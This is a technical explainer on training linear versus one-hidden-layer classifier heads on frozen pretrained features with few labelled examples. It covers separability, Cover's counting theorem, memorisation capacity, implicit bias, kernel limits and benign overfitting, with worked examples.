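# Linear and one-hidden-layer classifiers on frozen pretrained features when labelled examples are few

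## What is trained, and what the two classifiers can express

A pretrained neural network has already been trained on a large body of data, often millions of images or a great deal of text. People often reuse such a network without changing it. They run each new input through it, take a list of numbers that it computes along the way, and train a small classifier on those numbers. The classifier is usually either linear, which means it computes a weighted sum of the numbers, or a small neural network with one hidden layer of nonlinear units. The small network can express far more than the linear classifier, but when labelled examples are few, it often gets every training example right and still predicts new ones no better than the linear classifier does. This matters both to people who want a good classifier and to researchers who use these classifiers to study the pretrained network.

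### Frozen features

An image network turns a photograph of a diseased leaf into a vector, for example a list of 768 numbers. Because the network's weights are no longer updated, the same photograph always produces the same vector. Language models do this for text. The basic version of BERT computes 768 numbers for each word or word-piece in a sentence, and they depend on the neighbouring words. Vectors of this kind are called frozen features, and the small classifier on top of them is called the head. *AgriPath* (2026), a comparison of methods for recognising crop diseases, includes a head that is a single linear layer with 65 outputs. Its frozen features come from CLIP and SigLIP, two networks that learned to match images with captions.

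Freezing saves a lot of computing, since each input needs to pass through the large network only once. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) could process about 100 training examples per second by running them through ResNet-50, an image classifier, and 6,000 per second by reading stored features from disk. Freezing also means the new labels can influence only the head.

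### The two heads

Write z for the feature vector. The linear head computes

softmax(Wz + b).

The matrix W has one row of weights per class. For each class, the head multiplies each feature by its weight in that row, sums the products and adds the class's constant from b to get a score. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts W and b to raise the probability of the correct class on the labelled examples. Statisticians call this model logistic regression.

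The MLP head (for multilayer perceptron) has one more step:

softmax(W₂ g(W₁z + b₁) + b₂).

The MLP head first computes a set of weighted sums, W₁z + b₁, one for each hidden unit. The function g, here the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. W₂ and b₂ then act as a linear head on the hidden units, which are a new set of features that must also be learned from the labelled examples. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) compared heads of these two forms on linguistic tasks, with 1,000 hidden units as the default.

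The extra layer lets the classifier represent more functions only if g is nonlinear. Grosse points out in *Lecture 9*, notes for a machine-learning course, that two linear layers in a row can represent only what a single linear layer can, because the product W₂W₁ is itself a matrix.

An MLP head has far more parameters than a linear head. With two classes, either head needs only one score, positive for one class and negative for the other, because softmax depends only on the difference between the two classes' scores. A linear head on 768 features then has 768 weights and one constant, or 769 parameters. An MLP head with 256 hidden units has 768 × 256 = 196,608 weights and 256 constants in its first layer, and 256 weights and one constant in its second, or 197,121 parameters. With twenty labelled examples, that is about 38 parameters per example for the linear head and nearly 10,000 for the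 MLP head. Even the linear head can usually fit any assignment of labels to those twenty examples.

### A pattern that only the hidden layer can represent

Suppose a sentence's features include two numbers, one for the subject and one for the verb, each 1 if the word is plural and 0 otherwise. A classifier that detects disagreement must answer yes when exactly one of the two is plural. This pattern is called exclusive-or, and no linear head on these two features can classify all four combinations correctly.

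To prove this, let the score be w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + b, with a positive score meaning disagreement. The two cases of disagreement require w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, and adding them gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. The two cases of agreement require b < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, and adding those gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, which contradicts the first sum. *Linear Models 3, Neural Nets 1*, a set of University of Toronto lecture slides, gives a geometric proof. A linear head divides the plane with a straight line, and if two points lie on one side of the line, so does every point between them. The four cases are the corners of a square, and its centre is halfway between the two disagreement corners and also halfway between the two agreement corners. The centre would therefore have to lie on both sides of the line, which is impossible.

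Two hidden units are enough to solve the problem:

| Subject plural (z₁) | Verb plural (z₂) | Disagreement? | h₁ = g(z₁ + z₂) | h₂ = g(z₁ + z₂ − 1) | Score: h₁ − 2h₂ − ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | 0 | 0 | −½ |
| 0 | 1 | yes | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| 1 | 1 | no | 2 | 1 | −½ |

The first unit counts the plurals. The second outputs zero unless there are two plurals, in which case its weight of −2 brings the score back down.

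Points are linearly separable if a linear head can classify them all correctly, and these four are not. But separability depends on the features as well as the task. With the product z₁z₂ as a third feature, a linear head can classify all four cases correctly using the score z₁ + z₂ − 2z₁z₂ − ½. Grosse describes this solution in *Lecture 2, Part 1* but finds it unsatisfying, because somebody has to specify the features in advance and may need a very large number of them. Pretraining largely addresses this objection by supplying hundreds of features that nobody had to design. If the network already computes something close to "subject and verb disagree", a linear head only has to find it.

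The MLP head can express everything the two-class linear head can, and more. Any score s equals g(s) − g(−s), where g is the activation, so two hidden units can reproduce the linear head exactly. The MLP head's best possible fit to the training examples is therefore at least as good as the linear head's, but it may fit new examples worse. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026), a study of how CLIP represents spatial relations, trained both kinds of head on word counts as a baseline. Its MLP, which had two hidden layers, scored 0.218 on the study's measure of spatial signal, while logistic regression scored 0.359.

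### Training, validation and testing

Researchers measure the size of a head's training set in shots, the number of labelled examples per class. A five-shot task with two classes has ten training examples.

A careful experimenter divides the labelled data into three parts. The head learns from the training set, the validation set is used to choose settings such as the number of hidden units, and the test set gives the final accuracy. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026), for example, trains the linear head on 80% of the labelled training data, uses the remaining 20% to choose between configurations, and reports accuracy on a separate test set. Grosse explains why a separate validation set is needed. Choosing the number of hidden units by training accuracy could lead to a very large number, because a big enough layer can memorise its examples. If the experimenter used test accuracy instead,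 it would no longer be a realistic estimate of performance on new data.

The generalisation gap is accuracy on the training examples minus accuracy on new ones. A head with a large gap is overfitting, meaning it has learned patterns that hold in the training examples only by chance. Grosse gives the example of handwritten digits where, by chance, pixel number 122 is on in every training image of a 9 and off in all the others. A classifier that relies on that pixel gets all its training 9s right and fails on new ones. Such coincidences are more common in small training sets. A smaller gap does not always mean a better classifier, because a head with 100% training accuracy and 85% test accuracy is better than one with 84% and 82%, even though its gap is 15 points rather than 2.

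Weight decay, also known as L2 regularisation, is a common remedy for overfitting. It adds a penalty of λ times half the sum of the squared weights to the quantity that training minimises, where λ is a constant that the experimenter chooses. In gradient descent, this shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, hence the name. Grosse gives an example with two features that are identical throughout the training set. Weights of 1 and 1 make the same training predictions as weights of −8 and 10, but with λ = 1 the penalty is 1 for the first pair and 82 for the second. If a new example has a 1 in the first feature and a 0 in the second, the first pair predicts 1 and the second pair predicts −8. Frozen features often overlap heavily, though seldom so perfectly, and this is a good part of the reason to use weight decay on a linear head.

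Early stopping limits the length of training instead. The experimenter checks the error on the validation set after each pass through the training data (an epoch) and stops training once the error has not improved for a set number of epochs, called the patience. *Generalization in Deep Learning*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes early stopping as crucial when labels are noisy and of little benefit when they are clean and the classes are truly separable. *RADAR* (2026) uses typical settings for an MLP head: 512 hidden units, weight decay of 0.0001, at most 100 epochs and a patience of 10. It also uses dropout, which switches off a random tenth of the hidden units at each training step.

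### Two reasons to train a head

Some people train a head because they want to use its predictions. *Selective, Regularized, and Calibrated* (2026) is an example, although its task is outlining objects in images rather than classifying them. It put a small trainable MLP on a frozen image network. The average score for overlap between predicted and true outlines rose from 65.66 to 68.29 with one shot and from 75.20 to 77.91 with five, which is enough reason to keep the MLP for someone who needs the outlines.

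Others train a head to find out what the features contain, and a head used this way is called a probe. In the critical review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) says the first such studies may date from 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers to predict grammatical and other properties from word vectors. Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes for image networks the following year. They fitted a linear classifier to the features at each layer, blocking the training signal so that the network stayed unchanged. In ResNet-50 the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest point they measured. They thought it was premature to use probes with hidden layers. Fitting a linear head is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the best one, but adding a hidden layer removes that guarantee.

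An MLP head may be the better choice for building a classifier but the worse one for probing what the pretrained model represents. Suppose a language model's features record whether the subject is plural and whether the verb is plural, but the model never compares the two. An MLP head can learn the comparison from the labels and detect disagreement very well. This is useful for a grammar checker, but it doesn't show that the language model detects disagreement, because the head learned the comparison itself. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) gives this as the reason to keep probes shallow, since success with a rich enough family of probes may mainly reflect the probe's own capacity to learn.

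Not everyone accepts that simple probes are better. Hewitt and Liang note the counterargument that a linear probe would miss a useful property if the network encodes it nonlinearly. Belinkov reports that Pimentel and colleagues go further, holding that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information the features contain. Much of this dispute comes from people asking different questions, since features can contain information that a weighted sum cannot extract.

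Linear and MLP probes sometimes lead to the same conclusions. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, found this in preliminary experiments and kept the linear probes. Other researchers train both in order to compare their performance. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) looks for a signal of truth inside language models that answer medical questions. It compares a logistic probe with an MLP of 128 hidden units at the same layer, on the reasoning that if the MLP does substantially better, a single linear direction does not capture the whole signal.

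## What perfect training accuracy shows when examples are few

A linear head can memorise a small training set just as an MLP head can, although people often attribute the MLP head's perfect training accuracy to the extra parameters in its hidden layer. When there are no more examples than features, a linear head can almost always fit any labels, even random ones. Perfect training accuracy is then no evidence that the features are related to the labels.

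### Counting the labellings a linear head can fit

There are 2^N ways to label N points with two classes, and some of these labellings are linearly separable. Provided the points are in general position, the number of separable labellings depends only on how many points and dimensions there are. For a linear head without a constant term, whose boundary is a hyperplane through the origin, the number in D dimensions is

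C(N, D) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose D−1)].

Here (N−1 choose k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of N−1, which is zero if k is larger than N−1. General position means that every set of D or fewer of the vectors is linearly independent.

The result is usually called Cover's theorem, after a 1965 paper by the information theorist Thomas Cover. Cover had already given the proof in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964), where he traced the argument to the mathematician Ludwig Schläfli.

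Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves it by adding one point at a time. Take a separable labelling of the first N points. If some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, a tiny shift puts that point in either class, so the old labelling produces two new ones. Otherwise it produces only one. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so exactly C(N, D−1) of the old labellings produce two. This gives

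C(N+1, D) = C(N, D) + C(N, D−1).

A single point has two labellings, and applying the rule repeatedly from there gives the formula.

A constant term adds one dimension. If every feature vector gets an extra entry equal to 1, the constant is the weight on that entry, so a head with d features and a constant has D = d + 1. In the plane, D = 3, and four points with no three on a line have 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 separable labellings out of 16. For the four corners of the subject-and-verb square, the two inseparable labellings are "disagreement" and its opposite.

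If N is at most D, the sum in the formula covers a complete row of Pascal's triangle, which adds up to 2^(N−1). Doubling it gives 2^N, the total number of labellings, so every labelling is separable up to N = d + 1. If N = 2D = 2(d + 1), the sum covers exactly the first half of a row. Because the rows are symmetric, half of all labellings are then separable.

With hundreds of features, the change from nearly all to nearly none is abrupt. These are the shares for 768 features and a constant, using Orhan's normal approximation for the second and last rows:

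| Training examples | Share of labellings a linear head can fit |
|---|---|
| 769 or fewer | all |
| 1,400 | 99.99% |
| 1,538 | 50% |
| 1,700 | 0.004% |

A 16-shot task with two classes has 32 training examples, far below 769, so a linear classifier can separate all 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) labellings of them. Even with 385 shots per class, or 770 examples, it can separate all but two of the 2^770 labellings.

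### More than two classes

The same guarantee holds for several classes, as a system of linear equations shows. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the feature vectors, each with its extra 1, and let Y have one row per example and one column per class, with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. If N is at most d + 1 and the points are in general position, the rows of X are linearly independent, so XW = Y has a solution W for any Y. A head with weights W gives every training example a score of 1 for its correct class and 0 for the others. With 768 features and 16 examples per class, this works for up to 48 classes.

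Matching exact target scores is harder than separating the classes, so as examples are added, least squares loses the ability to fit arbitrary labels perfectly before linear classification does. *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels* (Gerace, Krzakala and colleagues, 2022) puts the threshold for random two-class labels at one example per dimension for least squares and two for linear classification.

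### Duplicates, effective dimension and weight decay

General position fails most obviously when the same photograph appears twice with different labels. No head can get both right, because the frozen features are identical. It also fails when three points lie on a line, since a linear head can't put the middle one in a different class from both ends. Exact coincidences like these are rare in features that vary continuously. Near-duplicates are more common and don't break the theorem, but some labellings of them require large weights. If two examples are 0.01 apart and have opposite labels, a linear head needs a weight vector of length at least 200 to score them 1 and −1.

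If some features are copies or fixed combinations of others, the rank (the number of independent directions) replaces the dimension, as Gerace and colleagues note. But even if 768 features had only 20 independent directions, a linear head could still fit about 96% of all labellings of 32 examples.

Features can vary a little in every direction but a lot in only a few, so their effective dimension can be lower than their rank. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, measured how variance was spread across feature directions for networks applied to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For ResNet-18, 205 of the 512 directions held 90% of the variance, and for EfficientNet-B0, another image classifier, 443 of 1,280 did. Cover's formula counts every direction in full, however little the features vary along it. But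 a head needs large weights to rely on a direction with little variation, and weight decay penalises large weights.

Without weight decay, no finite weights minimise the loss on separable data. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *RAPTOR*, a study of linear probes on language models, that once some weights separate the training set, scaling them up lowers the loss further, towards zero. Adding any L2 penalty gives a finite solution. The classifier can usually still fit the training set perfectly if the penalty is weak, but a strong penalty may prevent this even when the data are separable.

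With very strong weight decay, how well a head fits random labels depends on the features' effective dimension. If the two classes are equally common, the head's weights point from one class's average to the other's, with the boundary halfway between. Suppose the features are pure noise and the labels of 32 examples are random. If the noise is equally strong in all 768 directions, the head still gets practically every training example right, because each example pulls its own class's average noticeably towards itself. If the noise has only 20 directions, the head gets about 79% right. Gerace and colleagues found a related pattern when they fitted random labels to fixed features computed from real images. With almost no penalty, the training loss was the same as for random Gaussian inputs, however the features' variance was distributed, but with a larger penalty the loss depended on that distribution.

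A linear head can overfit badly when some training labels are wrong. In one experiment, Wang and Zhang replaced 40% of the training labels with wrong ones and trained linear heads on EfficientNet-B0 features from 4,000 images. With the default weight decay, test accuracy was 50.2%. Keeping only the highest-variance directions, with the number chosen on correctly labelled validation images, raised it to 84.1%. Keeping all the features and tuning the weight decay raised it to 85.9%. They conclude that the default head was using low-variance directions to fit the wrong labels. That is plausible, but much of the improvement came from having fewer dimensions. In their main experiment, which used 5,000 training images, keeping random directions raised accuracy by 27 points, compared with 36 for the highest-variance ones.

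### How much an MLP head can memorise

An MLP head needs only one of the 256 hidden units in a typical layer to memorise the 32 examples. Let s be the score of a linear head that separates them. Applying a ReLU to s gives a positive value for one class and zero for the other, so subtracting a small enough positive constant gives every example a score with the right sign.

Hidden units become useful for memorising larger training sets. Baum proved in 1988 that about N/d hidden units can fit any two-class labelling of N points in general position in d dimensions, using threshold units, which output 1 when their weighted sum is at least zero and 0 otherwise. *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues, 2020) describes the construction. It takes d points from the rarer class and draws the hyperplane through them, which misses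 all the other points. One threshold unit switches on just before the hyperplane and another just after it, so the first output minus the second is 1 in the thin slice between them and 0 everywhere else. The construction then repeats this for the next d points, and so on. With 5,000 examples and 768 features, the rarer class has at most 2,500 points, so four slices and eight units are enough. Bubeck and colleagues also showed that 4⌈N/d⌉ ReLU units, or 28 in this case, can fit any real-valued labels, not only classes.

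With 256 ReLU units and 768 features, the construction by Bubeck and colleagues can fit any labelling of 49,152 examples, compared with 769 for a linear head. Madden and Thrampoulidis (2023), in *Memory capacity of two layer neural networks with smooth activations*, proved a stronger result for common smooth activations, such as the sigmoid. An even number m of these units on d features can fit any outputs for at least md/2 points in almost any arrangement, or 98,304 examples for a head of the same size. They also proved an upper limit of m(d + 2), or 197,120 examples, so the true maximum is at most about twice the lower figure.

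An MLP head needs the points only to be distinct, not in general position. A 2017 result described in *An Exponential Improvement on the Memorization Capacity of Deep Threshold Networks* (2021) uses n ReLU units and 2n + d weights for n points. The construction projects the points onto a line on which no two coincide, and each unit bends the output once between neighbouring points. For 32 examples this takes 832 weights, hardly more than the linear head has. All these results show that suitable weights exist, but they don't guarantee that training will find them.

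### Comparing examples with dimensions

The first check is therefore how the number of distinct training examples compares with the number of features, which depends on how the experimenter extracts them. Alain and Bengio noted that the first few layers of Inception v3, an image classifier, have a few million features each when every position in the image counts separately. They trained their probes for that network on a fixed random subset of the features, because probes on all of them would take a lot of storage and might overfit, which would make the measurements meaningless.

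With at most d + 1 examples, both heads can be expected to reach 100% training accuracy whatever the labels mean. A perfect fit doesn't determine what a linear head will predict on new examples. If d is at least 32, and 32 training examples and one new example are in general position, every labelling of the 33 is separable, so two linear heads can agree on all the training examples and disagree on the new one. Cover called such a point ambiguous. By his formula, when there are many dimensions and the labels are drawn at random from the separable labellings, almost every new point is ambiguous until there are two examples per dimension, and a third still are at four per dimension.

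The head may still predict new examples well. Cover's calculation doesn't account for the fact that real classes tend to cluster, or that some training methods tend to put the boundary midway between them. *Curse of dimensionality*, on the pattern-recognition website 37steps, makes the more general objection that the theory treats all labellings as equally probable, which real ones never are. Gao and colleagues report that labelled features from language models are often nearly separable, yet the test accuracy of their tuned linear probes, at each model's best layer, ranged from about 72% to 99.9% across models and datasets. How well a head does on new examples depends on the labels and on which of the many perfect fits training selects.

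With so few examples, a head's failure to reach 100% training accuracy is more informative than its success. The cause may be two near-identical examples with conflicting labels, strong weight decay, or training that stopped too early. Low effective dimension or weight decay can make it hard to tell from the numbers of examples and features whether the head could fit arbitrary labels. Refitting it on shuffled labels with the same settings tests this directly. If training accuracy is still 100%, the original 100% was no evidence of a pattern.

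When there are well over 2(d + 1) examples, a perfect linear fit means the features and labels are almost certainly related. With 1,700 examples and 768 features, for instance, fewer than one in 10,000 random labellings would allow such a fit. The relation may still be unhelpful. If all the photographs of diseased leaves came from one farm, the head could be detecting the farm's soil.

The MLP head's training accuracy remains uninformative up to a much larger number of examples. With 5,000 examples and two classes, a linear head on 768 features has practically no chance of fitting random labels perfectly, while an MLP head with 256 units has far more capacity than it needs to do so. If the linear head gets 90% of those training examples right and the MLP head gets all of them, the extra 10 points may reflect a real nonlinear pattern or plain memorisation, and the only way to find out is to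 test both heads on new examples.

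## Why a hidden layer can fit every example and add nothing on new data

With few examples, training an MLP head to a perfect fit often produces a linear function plus a correction. The correction makes the head match the training labels but has almost no effect on its predictions for other inputs.

### Which perfect fit a linear head reaches

The margin of a linear head is the distance from its boundary to the nearest training example. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that when the training data are linearly separable, gradient descent without weight decay moves the boundary towards the one with the largest margin, even though the training loss has no margin term.

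This follows from the shape of the loss. If the two classes are labelled y = 1 and y = −1, and s is y times the head's score, then s is positive when the head classifies an example correctly. When s is large, the loss on that example is about e^(−s), which never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing. The example's contribution to the gradient is also proportional to e^(−s), so an example with s = 5 contributes about 150 times as much as one with s = 10. As the weights grow, these differences widen, until nearly all of the gradient comes from the examples closest to the boundary, the support vectors. The weight vector then points along a positive combination of the support vectors, which is the condition that identifies the maximum-margin solution.

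After k steps, the weights equal ŵ log k plus a remainder that stays bounded for almost all datasets. Here ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example an s of at least 1. The loss falls in proportion to 1/k, but the distance to the maximum-margin direction shrinks only in proportion to 1/log k. Halving that distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. However, *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (Bao, 2026) proves that gradient descent reaches partial alignment in far fewer steps than the long-run rate suggests.

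The result depends on the training method. Soudry and colleagues note that vanishingly small weight decay leads to the same solution, but larger weight decay generally doesn't, and that the Adam optimiser favours a different solution. A large margin is still desirable, because if new examples differ only a little from the training examples, a boundary far from the training examples will put most of the new ones on the correct side.

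For MLP heads, the closest equivalent needs stronger assumptions. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, Chizat and Bach (2020) studied a hidden layer with infinitely many units. They proved that if training converges, the limit also has the largest possible margin, but relative to a different measure of size. For a linear head, size is the length of the weight vector. For an MLP head, it is roughly the smallest total of absolute output weights that can produce the function when each unit's incoming weights have length one. The proof covers squared ReLU units rather than ordinary ReLU units, and it gives no estimate of how long training takes.

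These results explain why a classifier that fits every training example need not predict erratically on new data, but they don't explain why the hidden layer so often adds nothing. Whether it helps depends on how many examples it takes to learn a nonlinear pattern.

### How many examples a nonlinear pattern needs

In *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020) answered this question for very wide networks whose weights stay close to their random initial values. When a layer has very many units, tiny changes to each unit's weights can be enough to fit the labels. The network's output is then almost exactly a linear function of the changes in its weights, although it remains a nonlinear function of the features.

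Fitting such a network is equivalent to using a kernel method, which classifies a new example by its similarity to each training example. The score for a new feature vector z is

a₁K(z₁, z) + a₂K(z₂, z) + … + a_N K(z_N, z),

where z₁ to z_N are the training examples, K is a fixed measure of similarity and training chooses only the coefficients a₁ to a_N. The initial weights are random and favour no direction. If all feature vectors have the same length, K therefore depends only on the angle between its two inputs.

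Suppose every feature vector has squared length d, and let t be the dot product of two of them divided by d. This overlap is 1 for identical vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones. For ReLU units without constants, with both layers trained, working out the kernel gives approximately

K = 0.16 + 0.50t + 0.24t² + smaller terms,

with K = 1 when t = 1. The first two terms can produce only linear functions of the features, so any nonlinear pattern has to come from t² and the higher powers.

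Now suppose the features vary equally in all directions. With 768 features, the overlap between two different examples is typically about ±0.036 (1/√768), which squares to about 0.0013. An example's overlap with itself is 1, as is the square. The nonlinear part of the kernel is therefore almost zero except between an example and itself, so fitting one example through this part hardly changes the predictions for others.

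Ghorbani and colleagues turned this into a theorem about squared error. If N is well above d but well below d², a kernel method of this kind learns only the best linear approximation to the target. For 768 features, d² is about 590,000. Between d² and d³ the method also learns the quadratic part of the target, between d³ and d⁴ the cubic part, and so on. No other kernel that depends only on the angle does better. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023) point out in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* that the result covers fully connected networks of any depth, so more hidden layers wouldn't help in this setting either.

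The threshold is so high because a quadratic function of d features has d(d + 1)/2 quadratic terms, one for each square and one for each product of two different features. For 768 features, that is 295,296 quadratic terms, compared with only 768 linear ones. Without prior information about which terms matter, a method needs roughly as many examples as there are terms. With 20 features there would be only 210 quadratic terms, so a few hundred examples could be enough.

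The limitation also appears at moderate sizes. Ghorbani and colleagues simulated networks with a fixed random hidden layer and 20 to 100 features. The target was the sum of the squares of half the features minus the sum of the squares of the other half. These networks did no better than predicting a constant.

### How interpolation can act as extra weight decay

Misiakiewicz and Montanari show how a wide network can fit all its training labels even when it learns only the linear part of the target.

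The similarities between all pairs of training examples form an N × N matrix K, which is the sum of K₁, from the constant and linear terms, and K₂, from all the other terms. For evenly spread features, each diagonal entry of K₂ is 1 − 0.16 − 0.50 = 0.34, and each off-diagonal entry is about 0.0003. As long as N is well below d², K₂ is close to 0.34 times the identity matrix I.

Kernel ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty of strength λ, computes the coefficients as

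a = (K + λI)⁻¹y ≈ (K₁ + (λ + 0.34)I)⁻¹y,

where y is the list of training labels. The right-hand side is the formula for a linear model with penalty λ + 0.34. Even if the experimenter sets λ to zero, the network behaves on new examples like a linear head with weight decay. Misiakiewicz and Montanari call this self-induced regularisation.

A linear head with that much weight decay would miss the label of training example i by 0.34aᵢ. The nonlinear part of the network adds this missing amount at that example. It adds almost nothing at a new example, because a new example has little overlap with any of the training examples. The network therefore learns a linear function with a narrow spike at each training example. The spikes bring training accuracy to 100% but hardly affect test accuracy.

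### Why few-shot learning works at all

In practice, linear heads on pretrained features often do well with only 32 examples, although the theorem, taken literally, implies that neither head could learn anything from that few when there are 768 features. If N is well below d, the same reasoning rules out learning even the linear part, so the method can do no better than predict a constant.

The theorem doesn't apply as stated because pretrained features aren't evenly spread. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, a second paper by Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), analyses a model in which d₀ of the d directions have r² times the variance of the rest, and the target depends only on those d₀ directions. The theorem then holds with d replaced by an effective dimension, the larger of d₀ and d/r². Suppose 20 of 768 directions have 40 times the variance of the others. Then d/r²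 is about 19, the effective dimension is 20, and learning from a few dozen examples is no longer hopeless.

The assumption requires both that the features vary mostly in a few directions and that the classes differ along those same directions. If the labels depended on a low-variance direction, concentrating the variance in other directions would make the task harder.

There is reasonable evidence for the first half. In the two image networks described earlier, fewer than half of the directions held 90% of the variance, but that still meant hundreds of directions rather than 20. The structure may be simpler within a single class. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz et al., 2026) cites extensive research finding that the features of each class are locally low-dimensional. The second half is plausible whenever the new task resembles what the network learned in pretraining, since training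 a network to tell objects apart should make differences between objects prominent in its features. The success of few-shot linear heads is also evidence that the relevant directions are often prominent.

Low effective dimension also makes nonlinear patterns easier to learn. With an effective dimension of 20, the hidden layer needs to learn about 210 quadratic terms rather than 295,296. So if low effective dimension lets a linear head learn from a few dozen examples, it can also let an MLP head learn something extra from a few hundred, provided there is a nonlinear pattern that the linear head misses.

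### A worked example

A calculation with 768 features and 32 training examples, 16 per class, shows both outcomes. Every feature vector has squared length 768. A fixed share of this lies in the directions that carry the label, and the rest is noise spread evenly over the remaining directions.

In the linear task, the sign of an example's value along one direction gives its class. In the exclusive-or task, the class depends equally on two directions. An example belongs to one class if its signs along them agree and to the other if they differ. Each of the four sign combinations has eight training examples.

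The linear head is the maximum-margin classifier. The MLP head is the very wide ReLU network described above, fitted to labels of 1 and −1 without weight decay. Both fit all 32 training examples.

| Task | Share of squared length in the label directions | Training accuracy, both heads | Test accuracy, linear head | Test accuracy, wide MLP head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.13% (evenly spread) | 100% | 58% | 58% |
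| Linear | 1% | 100% | 94% | 94% |
| Linear | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Exclusive-or | 0.26% (evenly spread) | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Exclusive-or | 1% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Exclusive-or | 10% | 100% | 50% | 66% |
| Exclusive-or | 20% | 100% | 50% | 97% |

In the linear task with a 1% share, the MLP head's score on a training example is 1 in the direction of the correct label. About 0.16 of this comes from the direction that separates the classes, to which all 32 examples contribute. The other 84% of the score is memorisation, with 0.50 coming from the linear part of the kernel matching the example's noise with itself and 0.34 from the nonlinear spike.

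On a new example, the 0.16 remains and the rest disappears. Chance overlaps between the new example's noise and the noise in the training examples add a random amount, typically about 0.10. The head is right whenever this amount doesn't outweigh the 0.16. The ratio of 0.16 to 0.10 is 1.58 before rounding, which gives 94% accuracy if the random amount is normally distributed. The linear head has no nonlinear spike and memorises purely through the noise, but it has the same ratio and therefore the same test accuracy.

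In the exclusive-or task, the linear head performs at chance however prominent the label directions are, because any gain on one combination of signs is offset by a loss on another. The MLP head can use the squared overlap. With a 20% share, a new example has an overlap of about 0.2 with the eight training examples that share both its signs, and about −0.2 with the eight that have both signs reversed. All sixteen have the same label as the new example. Its overlap with the other sixteen is about zero. In the linear part of the kernel, the 0.2 and −0.2 overlaps cancel, but their squares are both 0.04, so they add up. The total is nearly twice the typical random error, which gives 97% accuracy.

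With a 1% share, the squares are 0.0001, and the same calculation gives an advantage of less than 1% of the random error. The hidden layer still classifies every training example correctly, but it has learned almost nothing that helps on new data.

The effective dimension roughly explains these results. With a 20% share, each of the two label directions has about 96 times the variance of a noise direction, so the effective dimension is about 768/96 = 8. Eight features have 36 quadratic terms, close to the number of training examples. With a 1% share, the effective dimension is about 200, which gives roughly 20,000 quadratic terms.

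The table's figures are approximate because the calculation treats the noise in different training examples as exactly perpendicular, so a simulation could differ by a point or so. The example is also simpler than real data, where a task is rarely purely linear or purely exclusive-or. If most of the signal is linear and only a little is quadratic, the MLP head will perform like the linear head until it has enough examples to learn the quadratic part.

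### When fitting wrong labels does harm

In the linear task, all the training labels were correct. If four of the 32 are wrong, two in each class, and the share stays at 1%, both heads still fit every label, including the wrong ones. Test accuracy on correctly labelled examples falls from 94% to about 85% for the linear head and 86% for the MLP head.

Most of this loss comes from the wrong labels pulling the two class averages together, not from interpolation. A linear head that only compares these averages, as a head with very strong weight decay does, gets about 88%. Fitting the labels exactly lowers accuracy by only another two or three points. The MLP head loses slightly less than the linear one because of its built-in weight decay.

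Researchers call interpolation benign overfitting when a model fits noisy labels exactly and its test error is still close to the best possible. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022), in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, proved that this can happen in a network with one hidden layer of any width. Their data form two clusters with centres at μ and −μ, and a small fraction η of the labels are wrong, in both training and test data. They train only the first layer, using a smooth relative of the ReLU. With high probability, the network fits all N training labels, and its test error is at most

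η + 2 exp(−N‖μ‖⁴/(Cd)),

where C is a constant. Since a fraction η of the test labels are themselves wrong, even a perfect classifier would have an error of about η. The second term becomes negligible when the clusters are far enough apart.

The proof requires enough dimensions that the training examples are almost perpendicular to one another. The network can then fit a mislabelled example using directions specific to it, without disturbing predictions on other inputs. Frei and colleagues also show that the loss falls at about the same rate on every example, so the mislabelled ones never dominate training.

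Frei and colleagues' theorem requires the number of features to be at least a constant times N² log N. Even if that constant were 1, 32 examples would require about 3,500 features. The theorem shows that benign overfitting is possible with a hidden layer, but it doesn't guarantee it for an MLP head on 768 features. Benign overfitting can also occur without a hidden layer. Chatterji and Long had already proved a similar result for maximum-margin linear classifiers, and Frei and colleagues extended their techniques.

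Whether interpolation is benign depends largely on how the features' variance is distributed. For linear regression, Misiakiewicz and Montanari give conditions under which the harm from label noise vanishes as N grows: the number of strong directions is small compared with N, and the remaining variance is spread over far more than N weak directions. The model can then fit the pattern with the strong directions and spread the noise thinly across the weak ones. These conditions fail if the variance falls off as a power of the direction's rank, for example in proportion to 1/k² for the k-th direction. There are then too few weak directions of similar size to dilute the noise, so some of it affects the predictions.

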